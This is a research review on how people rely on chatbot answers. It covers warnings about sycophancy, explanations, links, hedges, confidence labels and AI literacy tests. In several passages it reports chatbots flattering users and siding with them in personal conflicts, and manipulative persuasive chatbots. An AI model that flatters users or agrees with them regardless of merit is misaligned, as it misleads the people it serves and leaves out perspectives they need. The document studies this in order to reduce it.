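These outcomes measure influence rather than appropriate reliance. Some people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment must have been in the right, and a label would have counted as a success if it made them doubt that. People who said they were less likely to return to the chatbot might also return anyway, and nobody checked whether they did.

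### Why the warnings did so little

People may fail to recognise sycophancy in their own conversations. Someone can accept that chatbots flatter people and still believe that this chatbot agreed with them because they had a good case. Ibrahim and colleagues point to the third-person effect, people's tendency to think that a bias affects others more than themselves. If this explanation is right, the warning changes users' general belief about chatbots, but they don't apply that belief to the answer they are reading.

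The evidence that users fail to notice sycophancy is weaker than some papers suggest. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) states that users are unlikely to notice it, citing Noshin and colleagues. If this is their study of Reddit posts about sycophancy, it can't show how many people miss it. In Yu and Rau's study, people's ratings of sycophancy followed the intended order of the five levels, so they can recognise it when a researcher asks them to look. The labels also lowered participants' ratings of the chatbot they had just used, so some of them applied the warning to their own conversation. The shift was small, however, and many others may not have done so. Ibrahim and colleagues' main measures didn't include a direct question about whether the chatbot had agreed too readily in this dispute.

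The warning also gave people no way to correct for the problem. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint reports that sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or to consider that person's perspective. A user who distrusts such an answer still doesn't know what the other person would have said. Participants who talked to a less sycophantic model were more likely to hear about the other person's perspective. Part of sycophancy's measured effect may therefore come from information the chatbot leaves out, which a banner can't supply.

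This explanation fits the conflict experiment better than it fits Marvel and Ju's result. To resist a chatbot that makes them overconfident about politics, people only have to stay as confident as they were at the start, which requires no new information. But Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test the explanation in the conflict experiment, because they didn't compare a warning alone with a warning plus a method.

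A warning could include ways to reduce sycophancy. Turning a stated opinion into a question reduces it more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. For example, a user could ask "Was it fair to leave her out?" instead of explaining why it was fair. Stanford University (2026) reports that telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" also makes it more critical. Cheng advises against using AI as a substitute for people on such matters.

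*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) gives good reason to doubt the simpler explanation that one or two sentences above a chat window are generally too weak to change anyone's judgement. Its 3,208 American participants discussed housing policy or another political topic with a model that tried to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that language models can sound convincing, may present information selectively, and can be instructed to persuade.

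Without the warning, people's attitudes moved about 8 points on a 100-point scale toward the model's side. The warning cut this movement by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, telling people which side the model would argue for had no detectable additional benefit. The warning didn't significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI as a whole.

The important difference is probably whether the model argued for or against the person's view. The model in Orchinik and Rand's study argued against participants' initial views, except for people near the middle of the scale, for whom the direction was random. People who hear a case against their own opinion already have reasons to resist it, and the warning gives them a justification for using those reasons. A sycophantic chatbot takes the user's side, so the user may not have counterarguments ready or much want to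 find any. The studies also differed in topics, models and outcomes, so this comparison can't show that the direction of the argument caused the different results.

A message's content seems to matter more than whether people notice it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a label identifying the chatbot as AI had no meaningful effect on persuasion. Attitudes moved 13.1 points with the label and 12.6 without it, though 97.8% of the people who saw it remembered it. Disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent did reduce persuasion. Ibrahim and colleagues' plain AI label was also ineffective, probably because people already knew they were talking to a machine.

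A much stronger message might still work against sycophancy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that showed users a manipulative chatbot's tactics. With the interface, people's beliefs shifted less, and their ratings of the chatbot as ethical and reliable fell by 0.85 and 0.78 standard deviations, several times the effect of the sycophancy labels. But people may find it easier to act on a warning that a chatbot is working against them than on a warning that it is too supportive.

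Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that sycophancy may work through feelings, because their labels didn't change how understood, validated and cared for people felt. They cite a 2010 study by Chan and Sengupta in which flattery influenced people even when they recognised it as insincere. People who feel better about themselves after a conversation may keep that feeling even if they doubt the chatbot's objectivity. But Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test whether the feeling caused the influence, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

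Their suggestion that a warning may make people think they understand the system, and so rely on it more, also fits the evidence badly. They cite Puppart and Aru's lesson for Estonian students, among other work, but students who read that lesson rejected more of ChatGPT's correct solutions, and their acceptance of wrong ones didn't change significantly.

### Whether people who already expect sycophancy resist it better

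None of these studies measured whether people already believed before the conversation that chatbots tend to agree with their users, then tested whether those who did were less influenced. A warning experiment is not a full substitute, because someone who has watched a chatbot praise two opposite ideas may hold the belief more firmly, and remember it more readily, than someone who has just read a warning banner.

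Several studies measured something related to whether users expect flattery from a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues asked about familiarity with AI, but only after the conversation and as an exploratory measure. Cheng and colleagues conclude in a preprint that sycophancy can affect anyone, not just people who know little about technology. But a person can know a lot about technology without expecting a chatbot to flatter them, so this is weak evidence about the effect of that expectation. Orchinik and Rand cite earlier findings that people who distrust AI are less persuaded by it, but those findings concern a general attitude and models that argue against the user.

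Yu and Rau's six-item Perceived AI Sycophancy Scale is the closest existing measure. People use it to rate how sycophantic a response seems, but a measure that predicts reliance would have to capture what they expect before they see any response. Researchers could probably adapt some of the items, but would then have to show that people with high scores discount unwarranted agreement and still accept sound agreement.

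Which version of the belief people hold may matter a good deal. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic analysis of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These rates apply to one company's model at one time and depend on the classifier. If they are roughly right, a user who discounted all agreement would also discount a lot of honest support, while one who did so mainly for relationships and spirituality would discount less of it.

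## Experiments on explanations, citations and human-like presentation

Users can also judge an answer by its features, such as how much explanation it includes, whether it comes with links, or whether it opens with "I'm not sure". A belief about what such a feature means helps only if it is true of the model in question. Most experiments on these features add or remove one and record how many answers people accept. They seldom measure what people think the feature means, so researchers usually infer the belief from behaviour.

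### Explanations and links

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied which features people notice by having 16 participants think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. One question was whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. Participants' final answers agreed with ChatGPT's first response in 33 of 34 cases when that response was right, and in 9 of 13 when it was wrong.

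Participants judged answers mainly by their explanations, their sources and whether they contradicted themselves. One said that the more explanation ChatGPT gave, the more they could rely on it. In a second round, participants tried follow-up prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". They kept their answer in 44 of 47 cases, and their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8. Some became more confident because ChatGPT had repeated itself, which is weak evidence that it was right. Checking sources helped more. One participant accepted a wrong calculation about grains of rice on a Go board until a source showed that ChatGPT had the board's size wrong.

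Kim and colleagues then gave 308 people eight two-option questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from a fictitious language model called Theta, which was right half the time. Some responses contained only the answer, and others added an explanation, three links or both. Participants could open the links, but Kim and colleagues asked them not to search the web themselves. The table shows how often people's final answers matched Theta's, and the d' and c values calculated from those rates.

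| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| **With explanation** | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| **With links** | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| **With both** | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The negative d' values mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already thought.

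Explanations mostly made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Without links, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 5. With links, they raised acceptance of right answers by about 7 points and of wrong answers by about 9. People also wanted to ask fewer follow-up questions when they had an explanation, even if the answer was wrong.

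Links affected right and wrong answers differently (p = 0.002). Without an explanation, they raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10. The increase for right answers was not significant by itself, so the evidence that links reduce overreliance is stronger than the evidence that they reduce underreliance. People with links still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers.

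If people accepted answers at the rates in the table, links alone would lead to more good decisions than links with an explanation only if the model were right less than about 57% of the time. With a more accurate model, the explanation would lead people to accept more extra right answers than extra wrong ones.

### Contradictions

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, make the share about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83% of those with a consistent one. Kim and colleagues hadn't planned the contradictions, so part of the difference may come from the three questions themselves.

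In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues used the same questions but put contradictions into half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. Acceptance fell from 85% for consistent responses to 62% for contradictory ones, and people became warier of right answers too. Their accuracy was 45% with both kinds of response.

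Contradictions were equally common in right and wrong answers in this experiment, so they couldn't help people tell the two apart. With the explanations in the earlier experiment, a person who rejected every contradictory response would have avoided a quarter of the wrong answers without rejecting any right ones. A dozen questions are too few to show how often contradictions reveal errors in ordinary use, and readers may miss a contradiction in a long or technical answer.

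### Links as reassurance and as a way to check

People may take the presence of links as a sign that an answer is right, or they may open the links and check. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask GPT-4 their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations relevant to the answer, and others got random ones taken from earlier participants' questions.

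Citations raised trust even when they were random, though relevant ones raised it more. One citation had about the same effect as five. Participants hovered over a citation, which displayed its web address, for only 10% of the answers with citations. When they did this with random citations, their trust averaged 7.55, close to the 7.73 for answers without citations. Seeing the address may have lowered their trust, but people who already doubted the answer may also have been more likely to look. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) similarly reports that links and citations increased trust in AI search even when they were incorrect or hallucinated. Both results concern trust rather than reliance.

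In the experiment with Theta, links made participants more confident in their final answers, including when Theta was wrong. But they opened links in only about a quarter of the responses that had them, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. The next table separates these cases.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No links** | 72.7% | 80.5% | −0.26 |
| **Links, none opened** | 74.8% | 75.8% | −0.03 |
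| **Links, at least one opened** | 81.7% | 63.0% | 0.57 |

People who were shown links but left them closed accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than people without links. They should have accepted more if links only reassured people. Most of the benefit seems to come from opening the links, but people who open them may be more careful in general, and Kim and colleagues couldn't randomise who did.

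Links can therefore help people who have no accurate belief about what links mean. Someone who opens a link out of curiosity may find an error missed by someone who knows that chatbots invent sources but doesn't open the link. A contradiction helps only if the reader notices it and understands that it makes the answer doubtful. Teaching people about cues might help them notice and interpret contradictions, and a company could make links more useful by showing the relevant passage next to the claim.

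The experiment probably overstates how much links help in ordinary use. Participants without links had no permitted way to check an answer, while most chatbot users can search the web, so links only make checking easier for them. The links in the experiment were also real, relevant and mostly accurate. An invented link, or a real one that doesn't support the claim, could reassure people who don't open it and waste the time of those who do.

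A better experiment would vary separately whether the answer is right and whether the citation supports it. Sohn, Hong and Park partly did this in a pilot study, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by showing people relevant or unrelated citations, with or without "I'm not sure", and recording whether they opened the source. After opening it, participants adopted 58% of answers with a relevant citation and 16% of those with an unrelated one. The study had only six participants, and its averages are hard to reconcile. If each trial counts equally, people who hadn't opened the source adopted about 99% of answers with unrelated citations but 62% of answers with relevant ones, although they had no way to tell the two apart.

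### Hedges and confidence labels

People rely much more on answers that sound confident. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% when it began with "I am certain it's". This tendency helps people only if the model hedges more when it is wrong.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an experiment with 404 people, shows that hedges may also help in another way. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resource. Most also saw answers, half of them wrong, based on responses collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. One group saw these answers without hedges. In two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems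 to me") and impersonal for the other ("It's unclear, but it seems like"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether the answer was right.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No hedges** | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 |
| **Impersonal hedges** | 88.7% | 59.9% | 0.96 |
| **First-person hedges** | 90.2% | 52.2% | 1.24 |
| *Their unhedged answers* | 92.9% | 56.4% | 1.31 |
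| *Their hedged answers* | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 |

The last two rows divide the answers that the first-person group saw by whether they had a hedge. A hedge lowered acceptance of both right and wrong answers and left d' almost unchanged, as one would expect from a random cue. But even on answers with no hedge, this group accepted fewer wrong answers than the group without hedges.

The most likely explanation is that occasional hedges led people to check more answers. Participants in the first-person group reported searching the web more often for hedged answers than for unhedged ones (34% against 23%). They also reported more searching overall than the group without hedges (27% against 19%), but that difference could be due to chance. The analysis that separated right from wrong answers was also exploratory. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who had no AI answers, nearly all of whom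 searched the web, still got more right than any other group.

Participants in this experiment also reported what they thought the cue meant. Of the 186 who saw hedges, 102 thought the system hedged when it couldn't answer a particular question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem human. The most common belief was reasonable but false in this experiment. It may still have helped people by giving them a reason to check.

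Users can interpret confidence labels in even more ways. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight regular AI users. Some took a percentage as the chance the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so the user didn't need to. Several participants switched between meanings during the interview. A user who reads "85% confident" as "already checked" has less reason to look for errors than one who reads it as a 15% chance of being wrong.

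Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots included a confidence label, source icons or both, and the researchers varied the labels independently of whether the answer was right. Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

Among people who saw a confidence indicator, answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low confidence averaged 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77, and wrong answers 3.62. One of the wrong answers gave a starting dose five times too high. The confidence label carried no information, but it influenced people about as much as whether the answer was right.

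Participants saw the source icons in screenshots and couldn't open them, so the icons could serve only as a visual cue. Answers with source icons alone had the highest average accuracy rating, 3.79, but no difference between types of indicator was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment measured ratings of a single answer, not reliance, so it doesn't show what people would do after seeing many labels and learning how often the labels were right.

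When participants learned that an answer was wrong, their trust fell more if the answer had come with a high-confidence label. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge confident errors more harshly. But people who saw those labels also tended to rate the chatbot more favourably at first, so their ratings had further to fall.

### Machines, tools and companions

Other cues affect how people think of the model as a whole. The warm chatbot in Yazan and colleagues' experiment differed in how it wrote, but Chen and colleagues changed how language models were described to people. They randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit, and the third as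 possible companions with intentions of their own.

Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities. People who watched the companion video gave higher ratings than everyone else for cognitive capacities, such as knowing or remembering things (5.00 against 4.47), and for emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62). The video didn't make them trust the output more. They rated their trust at 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 for people who watched the tool video. People can therefore believe that a model has a richer mental life without believing that it is more accurate.

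Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants, who also answered eight of the questions to which Theta gave right or wrong, consistent or contradictory responses. The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities. But the four groups accepted almost the same share of Theta's answers, from 74% after the tool video to 77% after the companion video.

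The machine video did change how people responded to contradictions. People who watched it accepted 87% of consistent responses and 57% of contradictory ones, compared with 62% of contradictory responses across all groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of models as machines may keep people vigilant. People may have become better at noticing contradictions or more inclined to treat them as a bad sign. But the analysis combined right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show that the video made people better at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

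Chen and colleagues also found that people who attributed stronger cognitive capacities to language models accepted more of Theta's answers (a log-odds coefficient of 0.163 per point, p = 0.01). For someone who accepts 75% of answers, rating those capacities one point higher corresponds to accepting about 78%. Beliefs about emotional capacities had no clear relation to acceptance.

This is one of the few direct links between a specific belief and reliance, but it doesn't show that the belief leads to better or worse decisions. The regression has no interaction term between belief and correctness, so people with the belief may accept more answers, whether correct or incorrect. Half of the participants also rated the model's capacities after answering the questions. Among participants who had watched the companion or tool video, those who rated the model after working with Theta's responses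 gave lower cognitive ratings than those who rated it before. Some of the link may therefore exist because people noticed contradictions, rejected the answers and then thought less of the model.

The videos' lack of effect on overall reliance doesn't rule out a causal effect of the belief either. In the first experiment, the companion video raised cognitive ratings by about half a point. If the relation were entirely causal, a change that large would raise acceptance from 75% to about 76.5%, which the experiment was too imprecise to detect. The second experiment also excluded people who used language models more than twice a week, and regular users may hold firmer beliefs that a short video would change less.

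### How to measure a cue belief directly

Before the task, a researcher could ask people to estimate how many of 100 chatbot answers with links are right, and how many of 100 without links. The difference would measure how strongly a person takes links as a sign of accuracy. If someone says 90 and 60 but the true numbers are 80 and 78, that person gives links far too much weight. The same questions would work for explanations, hedges or contradictions.

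The researcher would then randomise which answers have links and test whether links raise acceptance more among people who hold the belief more strongly. If they do, the belief is associated with using links as a cue. To test whether the belief makes people more selective, the right and wrong answers must also have links about as often as the chatbot's right and wrong answers do in ordinary use. Most of these experiments instead added cues at random.

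The study would also need to record whether people open the links, because their accounts may be unreliable. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, participants said they had read the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, but opened links for only 31% to 35%. One participant explained that they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title gave the same answer. Some participants may have counted reading the list of links as reading the sources.

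Even a good questionnaire would miss cues that influence people without their knowledge, and explanation length may have been such a cue in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. If people who deny using a cue respond to it as strongly as people who admit using it, correcting the stated belief is unlikely to change which answers they accept.

Some cue beliefs may also depend on a belief about how the model works. Nine of the 16 people in the think-aloud study thought ChatGPT's explanations at least partly described how it had reached its answer. Others, mostly people with technical knowledge, rejected this, and one pointed out that the explanations describe how a person would normally reach the answer. People who take an explanation as a record of the model's reasoning have more reason to be reassured by it. A larger study could measure this belief before the task and test whether people who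 hold it accept more wrong answers when the answers include an explanation.

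## Knowledge tests of AI literacy

Researchers can measure people's beliefs before a task by writing new questions or using an existing test of AI literacy. Tests with right and wrong answers seem well suited to this, because many beliefs about model errors are also right or wrong, but such tests are still fairly uncommon. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) cites a 2024 review that found 16 AI literacy scales, only three of which tested what people knew or could do. The other 13 asked people to rate themselves, and such ratings have so far had little relation to test scores.

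### How researchers build and validate a test

The Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test (GLAT) has 20 multiple-choice questions for university students. Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (*GLAT*, 2024) listed 25 concepts from 19 sources, including research papers and material from AI companies. They wrote a question for each concept and based the wrong options on common misconceptions.

Two hundred students then answered the draft questions. Jin and colleagues calculated each question's difficulty (the share of students who got it right) and its discrimination (how much better students with high total scores did on it than students with low ones). They dropped five questions whose discrimination was below 0.3.

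This procedure makes sense for measuring one general ability, but it can remove questions about specific beliefs. Someone may have learned from experience that chatbots back down when users object, without knowing what a token is. If this is common, answers to a question about backing down will have little relation to answers on the rest of the test. The developers would drop the question, even if it predicted reliance better than any they kept. One of the five questions that Jin and colleagues dropped asked what happens when a story becomes longer than the amount of text a model can process at once. A user who knows the answer has some idea of when a chatbot will lose track of earlier instructions.

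Chance also affects which questions a test keeps. In *Generative AI Literacy of Incoming American College Students*, Finney, Mehou and colleagues (2026) gave all 25 questions to 6,746 new students at two American universities. Two of the five dropped questions discriminated well enough in this much larger sample, although Finney and colleagues measured discrimination with a somewhat different index.

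Test developers usually go on to model how the chance of a right answer depends on a person's ability:

P(right) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The letter b is the question's difficulty, a is its discrimination, and c is the chance that someone with very low ability guesses the right answer. Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, estimated these values for AICOS, a German test. For a question on what a prompt is, a was 1.00, b was −1.45 and c was 0. With these values, the formula gives an average person an 81% chance of answering correctly, and someone one standard deviation below average a 61% chance. Jin and colleagues found that GLAT needed no guessing term.

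Reliability is about how consistently a test measures whatever it measures. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, where k is the number of questions:

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances / variance of total scores)

If the questions have nothing in common, the variance of the total score equals the sum of the question variances, and alpha is 0. GLAT had an alpha of 0.80 among 355 students in Jin and colleagues' second sample and 0.77 in Finney and colleagues' study, where scores had a standard deviation of 4 points out of 20. With that standard deviation and an alpha of 0.77, a student's score would typically be off by about 2 points, so a gap of one or two points between two students is weak evidence that they differ in AI literacy.

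Unreliable measures also make real correlations look weaker. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If GLAT's reliability is 0.77 and a short experiment measures reliance with a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.19.

A high alpha means only that people's answers to the test's questions correlate with one another. To find out whether the scores predict anything else, researchers compare them with an outside criterion, such as grades or job performance. To show that a test measures beliefs that help people rely on chatbots appropriately, researchers would have to compare scores with how often people accept a chatbot's right answers and how often they accept its wrong ones.

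### What GLAT asks about model errors

The table sorts GLAT's 20 questions by subject and by the kind of belief they test. Some questions could fit in more than one row.

| Subject | Questions | Kind of belief |
|---|---|---|
| **Hallucination** | 2 | General belief about error, and how to check |
| **Out-of-date information** | 2 | Conditional belief, and how to fix a company's chatbot |
| **Tasks that models do accurately** | 1 | Conditional belief |
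| **Bias in hiring** | 1 | Conditional belief |
| **Effect of the prompt** | 2 | General belief, and how to write prompts |
| **How models generate or retrieve text** | 3 | Mechanism belief |
| **Models whose reasoning nobody can follow** | 1 | Mechanism belief |
| **Faked video** | 1 | Cue belief |
| **Invented citations, sycophancy, overconfident wording, unfaithful explanations** | 0 | |
| **Definitions, copyright, privacy, limits on content** | 7 | None about errors |

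One of the hallucination questions describes an AI tool's summary of a research paper on screen time and children's attention, and asks what the student should do next. The options are to accept the summary, ask the tool for more details, get a second summary from another tool, or compare the summary with the paper. The question doesn't use the word "hallucination", so students don't need to know the term. Shoufan and Esmaeil found that some students check an answer by going back to the same model, so the question tests something useful. But a student who chooses to compare the summary with the paper may never think to doubt a summary unprompted.

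The other hallucination question asks how far a student should trust a language model's information for an assignment. Two of the four options tell the student to verify the information and differ only on whether models are generally more trustworthy than internet sources. A student who chooses the wrong one of these loses the point but would check the information just as much as a student who chooses the right one.

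In GLAT's only question about cues, students choose which feature would confirm that a video of a public figure is not AI-generated: a familiar voice, a professional look, smooth picture quality or none of these. In the pilot, 80% answered correctly. The same reasoning would protect them from trusting an invented dissertation title because it comes with a real university and a plausible year, but students who know that a polished video can be fake may still take a precise reference as a sign of accuracy.

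The question about how a language model generates text was much harder. Only 27% of students answered it correctly in both the pilot and Finney and colleagues' study, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. One wrong option, that the model analyses and summarises large amounts of web content, resembles the lookup belief that many respondents chose in the Searchlight poll. In the pilot, 72% answered the question about the paper summary correctly. Many students evidently know that they should check a model's answers even though they don't know how it produces them.

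A single total score combines all these beliefs. A student who has caught chatbots inventing references can use that experience on at most two questions, both about hallucination. Another student can earn three points for knowing what a token, zero-shot learning and artificial general intelligence are. The second student could therefore score higher without being better at deciding which references to look up.

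### What GLAT scores predict

Jin and colleagues tested GLAT against performance on a separate task, with 83 students from medicine, nursing and other health subjects. The students first took GLAT and a short test of how well they read charts, and rated their own ChatGPT skills. They then studied three charts of nurses' movements and conversations in a simulated ward, wrote 100 words about them and answered six multiple-choice questions. They did this first alone, then again with new data in the charts and help from a chatbot built on GPT-4o.

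Jin and colleagues then used the other four measures to predict participants' scores with the chatbot. Each coefficient in the table is how many standard deviations that score changes when one measure rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

| | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| **GLAT** | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| **Chart-reading test** | 0.32 | 0.004 |
| **Score without the chatbot** | 0.10 | 0.37 |
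| **Self-rated ChatGPT skills** | −0.16 | 0.12 |

The 95% confidence interval for GLAT, calculated from the published statistics, runs from about 0.01 to 0.43, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no relation to a fairly strong one. Jin and colleagues conclude that improving students' AI literacy has a direct effect on how well they use AI tools, but they didn't change anyone's literacy. Careful readers would probably do better on both GLAT and comprehension questions about charts. The chart-reading test and the score without the chatbot account for some of this, but six questions and a paragraph are a rough measure of what a student can do alone.

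The study also didn't measure students' decisions about whether to rely on an answer. Jin and colleagues didn't plant errors in the chatbot's responses or record which of its statements were wrong. If nearly all of them were right, a student who accepted everything would have done well, and a more suspicious student with the same ability to spot errors would have done worse. The study links general knowledge about AI to performance on one task, but it can't show whether that knowledge made students more selective about what they accepted.

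Later studies tested many more students but didn't give them a task to do with a chatbot. In Finney and colleagues' study, new students answered 59% of the GLAT questions correctly. Their scores were almost unrelated to how often they used AI for academic work (a correlation of −0.04) or to whether they thought it helped their learning (−0.02).

The one apparent exception was the 61 students who said they always relied on AI for academic work. They averaged 6.9 points out of 20, about five fewer than most other students. Finney and colleagues take this as evidence that students with low AI literacy tend to overuse AI tools. But guessing on every question would give an average of 5 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9, and the 26 students in this group at James Madison University averaged 6.0 points, with a standard deviation of 2.1. The students took the test unsupervised, and it had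 no consequences for them. Many of these 26 may have answered without reading the questions, including the one about how often they relied on AI.

Careless answers can also make a test look more reliable than it is. Castleton (2026) analysed GLAT answers from 543 graduating students at James Madison University for a master's thesis and found that the test's reliability fell below the usual thresholds. Castleton suggests that earlier estimates may have been too high because they came from unfiltered data on low-stakes tests.

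For example, suppose 90% of students have a 60% chance of getting each question right, the other 10% guess, and students don't differ in any other way. Alpha for a 20-question test would then be 0.48, although the test would measure only whether students tried. Real students differ in knowledge, so GLAT must measure more than effort, but a group of careless students would still raise its alpha.

Castleton also found no correlation between GLAT scores and how often students used AI or what they thought of it. These findings don't count against GLAT as a test of knowledge, since frequent users don't necessarily know more. They are also weak evidence about reliance, because someone can use a chatbot every day and still check its answers.

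### Tests for the general population

AICOS, the AI Competency Objective Scale, covers AI much more broadly. Markus and colleagues collected 282 questions, mostly from existing tests and online courses, and cut them to 107. They tested those on 514 adults living in Germany and kept 51 questions, with an alpha of 0.83. The questions cover six areas: understanding AI, applying it, creating it, detecting it, its ethics, and generative AI.

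Only nine of the 51 questions are about generative AI. Even if all nine were about language model errors, the total score would mainly reflect other knowledge. According to *Items in the AICOS Long Version*, one question that appears in both the long and short versions shows a decision tree, a diagram that sorts things step by step, and asks which category a blueberry falls into. Answering it requires careful reading but no knowledge of when a chatbot is likely to be wrong.

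Markus and colleagues also validated AICOS mainly against technical knowledge. People with a computer science background scored higher than others, and scores correlated at 0.42 with results on a quiz of five technical questions. They call this predictive validity, although participants took the quiz straight after the test. They acknowledge that knowledge is often only weakly related to behaviour, and they recommend adding practical tasks.

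The later short version, AICOS-S, has 12 questions. Verí reports that the test's developers gave it to 2,131 German-speaking adults, that half of them got about eight or more questions right, and that its alpha was 0.71. With 12 questions for six areas, the scores for single areas were too unreliable to use, so researchers can't use the short version to measure what people understand about generative AI in particular.

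SAIL4ALL, another test for adults, has the opposite structure. It covers four broad themes, and Verí notes that the answers don't support combining them into one total score. Separate scores are better for research on specific beliefs, as long as each theme's score is reliable by itself. People can answer SAIL4ALL's questions with true or false, or on an agreement scale. The scale may be more useful for studying reliance because it can record how strongly someone holds a belief, while a person who guesses between true and false will be right half the time.

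Some tests are designed to measure whether people know AI's limits. Li, Gao and Rau (2024), in *Development of an AI Literacy Scale Using Multiple-Choice Questions*, gave 12 questions to 230 people in China. Each question had five options, and people gained a point for each option they judged correctly and lost one for each they misjudged, so guessing earned nothing on average. Li and colleagues sorted the answers into three groups, one of which, "limitations", consists of a single question on matching AI products with what they can and can't do. The limitations score therefore depends on which products that question includes.

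The 26-item scale by Klein-Avraham and colleagues (2026) comes closest to testing how people judge AI's claims. It distinguishes content knowledge, procedural knowledge and epistemic knowledge (how to interpret and judge information from AI). Each kind covers the technology, its users and society. The scale could in principle distinguish someone who knows what a token is from someone who knows what would count as support for a chatbot's claim.

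Klein-Avraham and colleagues tested the scale with 800 internet users in Israel. According to Verí, people who had more epistemic knowledge or knew more about AI and society trusted generative AI less. Verí takes this as a sign that more informed users did not simply become more trusting. But the survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show how learning affects a person's trust. People who already distrust AI may read more about its problems.

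Lower trust is not evidence of better decisions either. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted chatbots less agreed less with both right and wrong answers. Epistemic knowledge might likewise make people more suspicious of every answer, or it might make them doubt mainly the answers that lack support, which would be an improvement. We can't tell which from an average trust rating.

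The validation evidence for these tests doesn't include how often people accept right and wrong answers. Verí notes that neither GLAT nor the Israeli scale directly measures how well people adjust their reliance. A researcher could give people one of these tests some days before they work with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong, and check whether those with higher scores are more selective about which answers they accept. If the two or three questions about hallucination predicted selectivity better than the total score, the rest of the test would be unnecessary for this purpose.

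### Why answer keys expire

A knowledge test needs an answer key, but the right answer to a question about AI can change. In one GLAT item, test-takers judge whether it is true that a language model is unlikely to summarise the latest financial market trends accurately in real time. Jin and colleagues list the knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data end, among the concepts the test covers. The intended answer is therefore presumably "true", because the model's information may be out of date.

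This is a useful conditional belief about a chatbot without web search. A chatbot with web search can look up today's prices, and a user who knows this may answer "false" and lose a point. The expected answer is defensible because the question is about the model, not the product around it, but most people know only the product. Someone who gives the expected answer might reject a correct summary of information the chatbot had just looked up.

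A chatbot with web search still makes errors, but users should look for different ones. It may find a current report and misread it, or cite a page that doesn't support its claim. A revised test question would have to cover these errors, and would need revising again when they become rare.

Answer keys can also go out of date as models improve. One GLAT question is which task generative AI can do with a high degree of accuracy, and the wrong options include diagnosing rare diseases. The better models get at diagnosis, the harder it is to defend marking that option wrong. Li and colleagues dropped a question on which abilities AI didn't have yet but might gain, because the answers had little relation to those on the other questions. Its key would also soon have needed rewriting.

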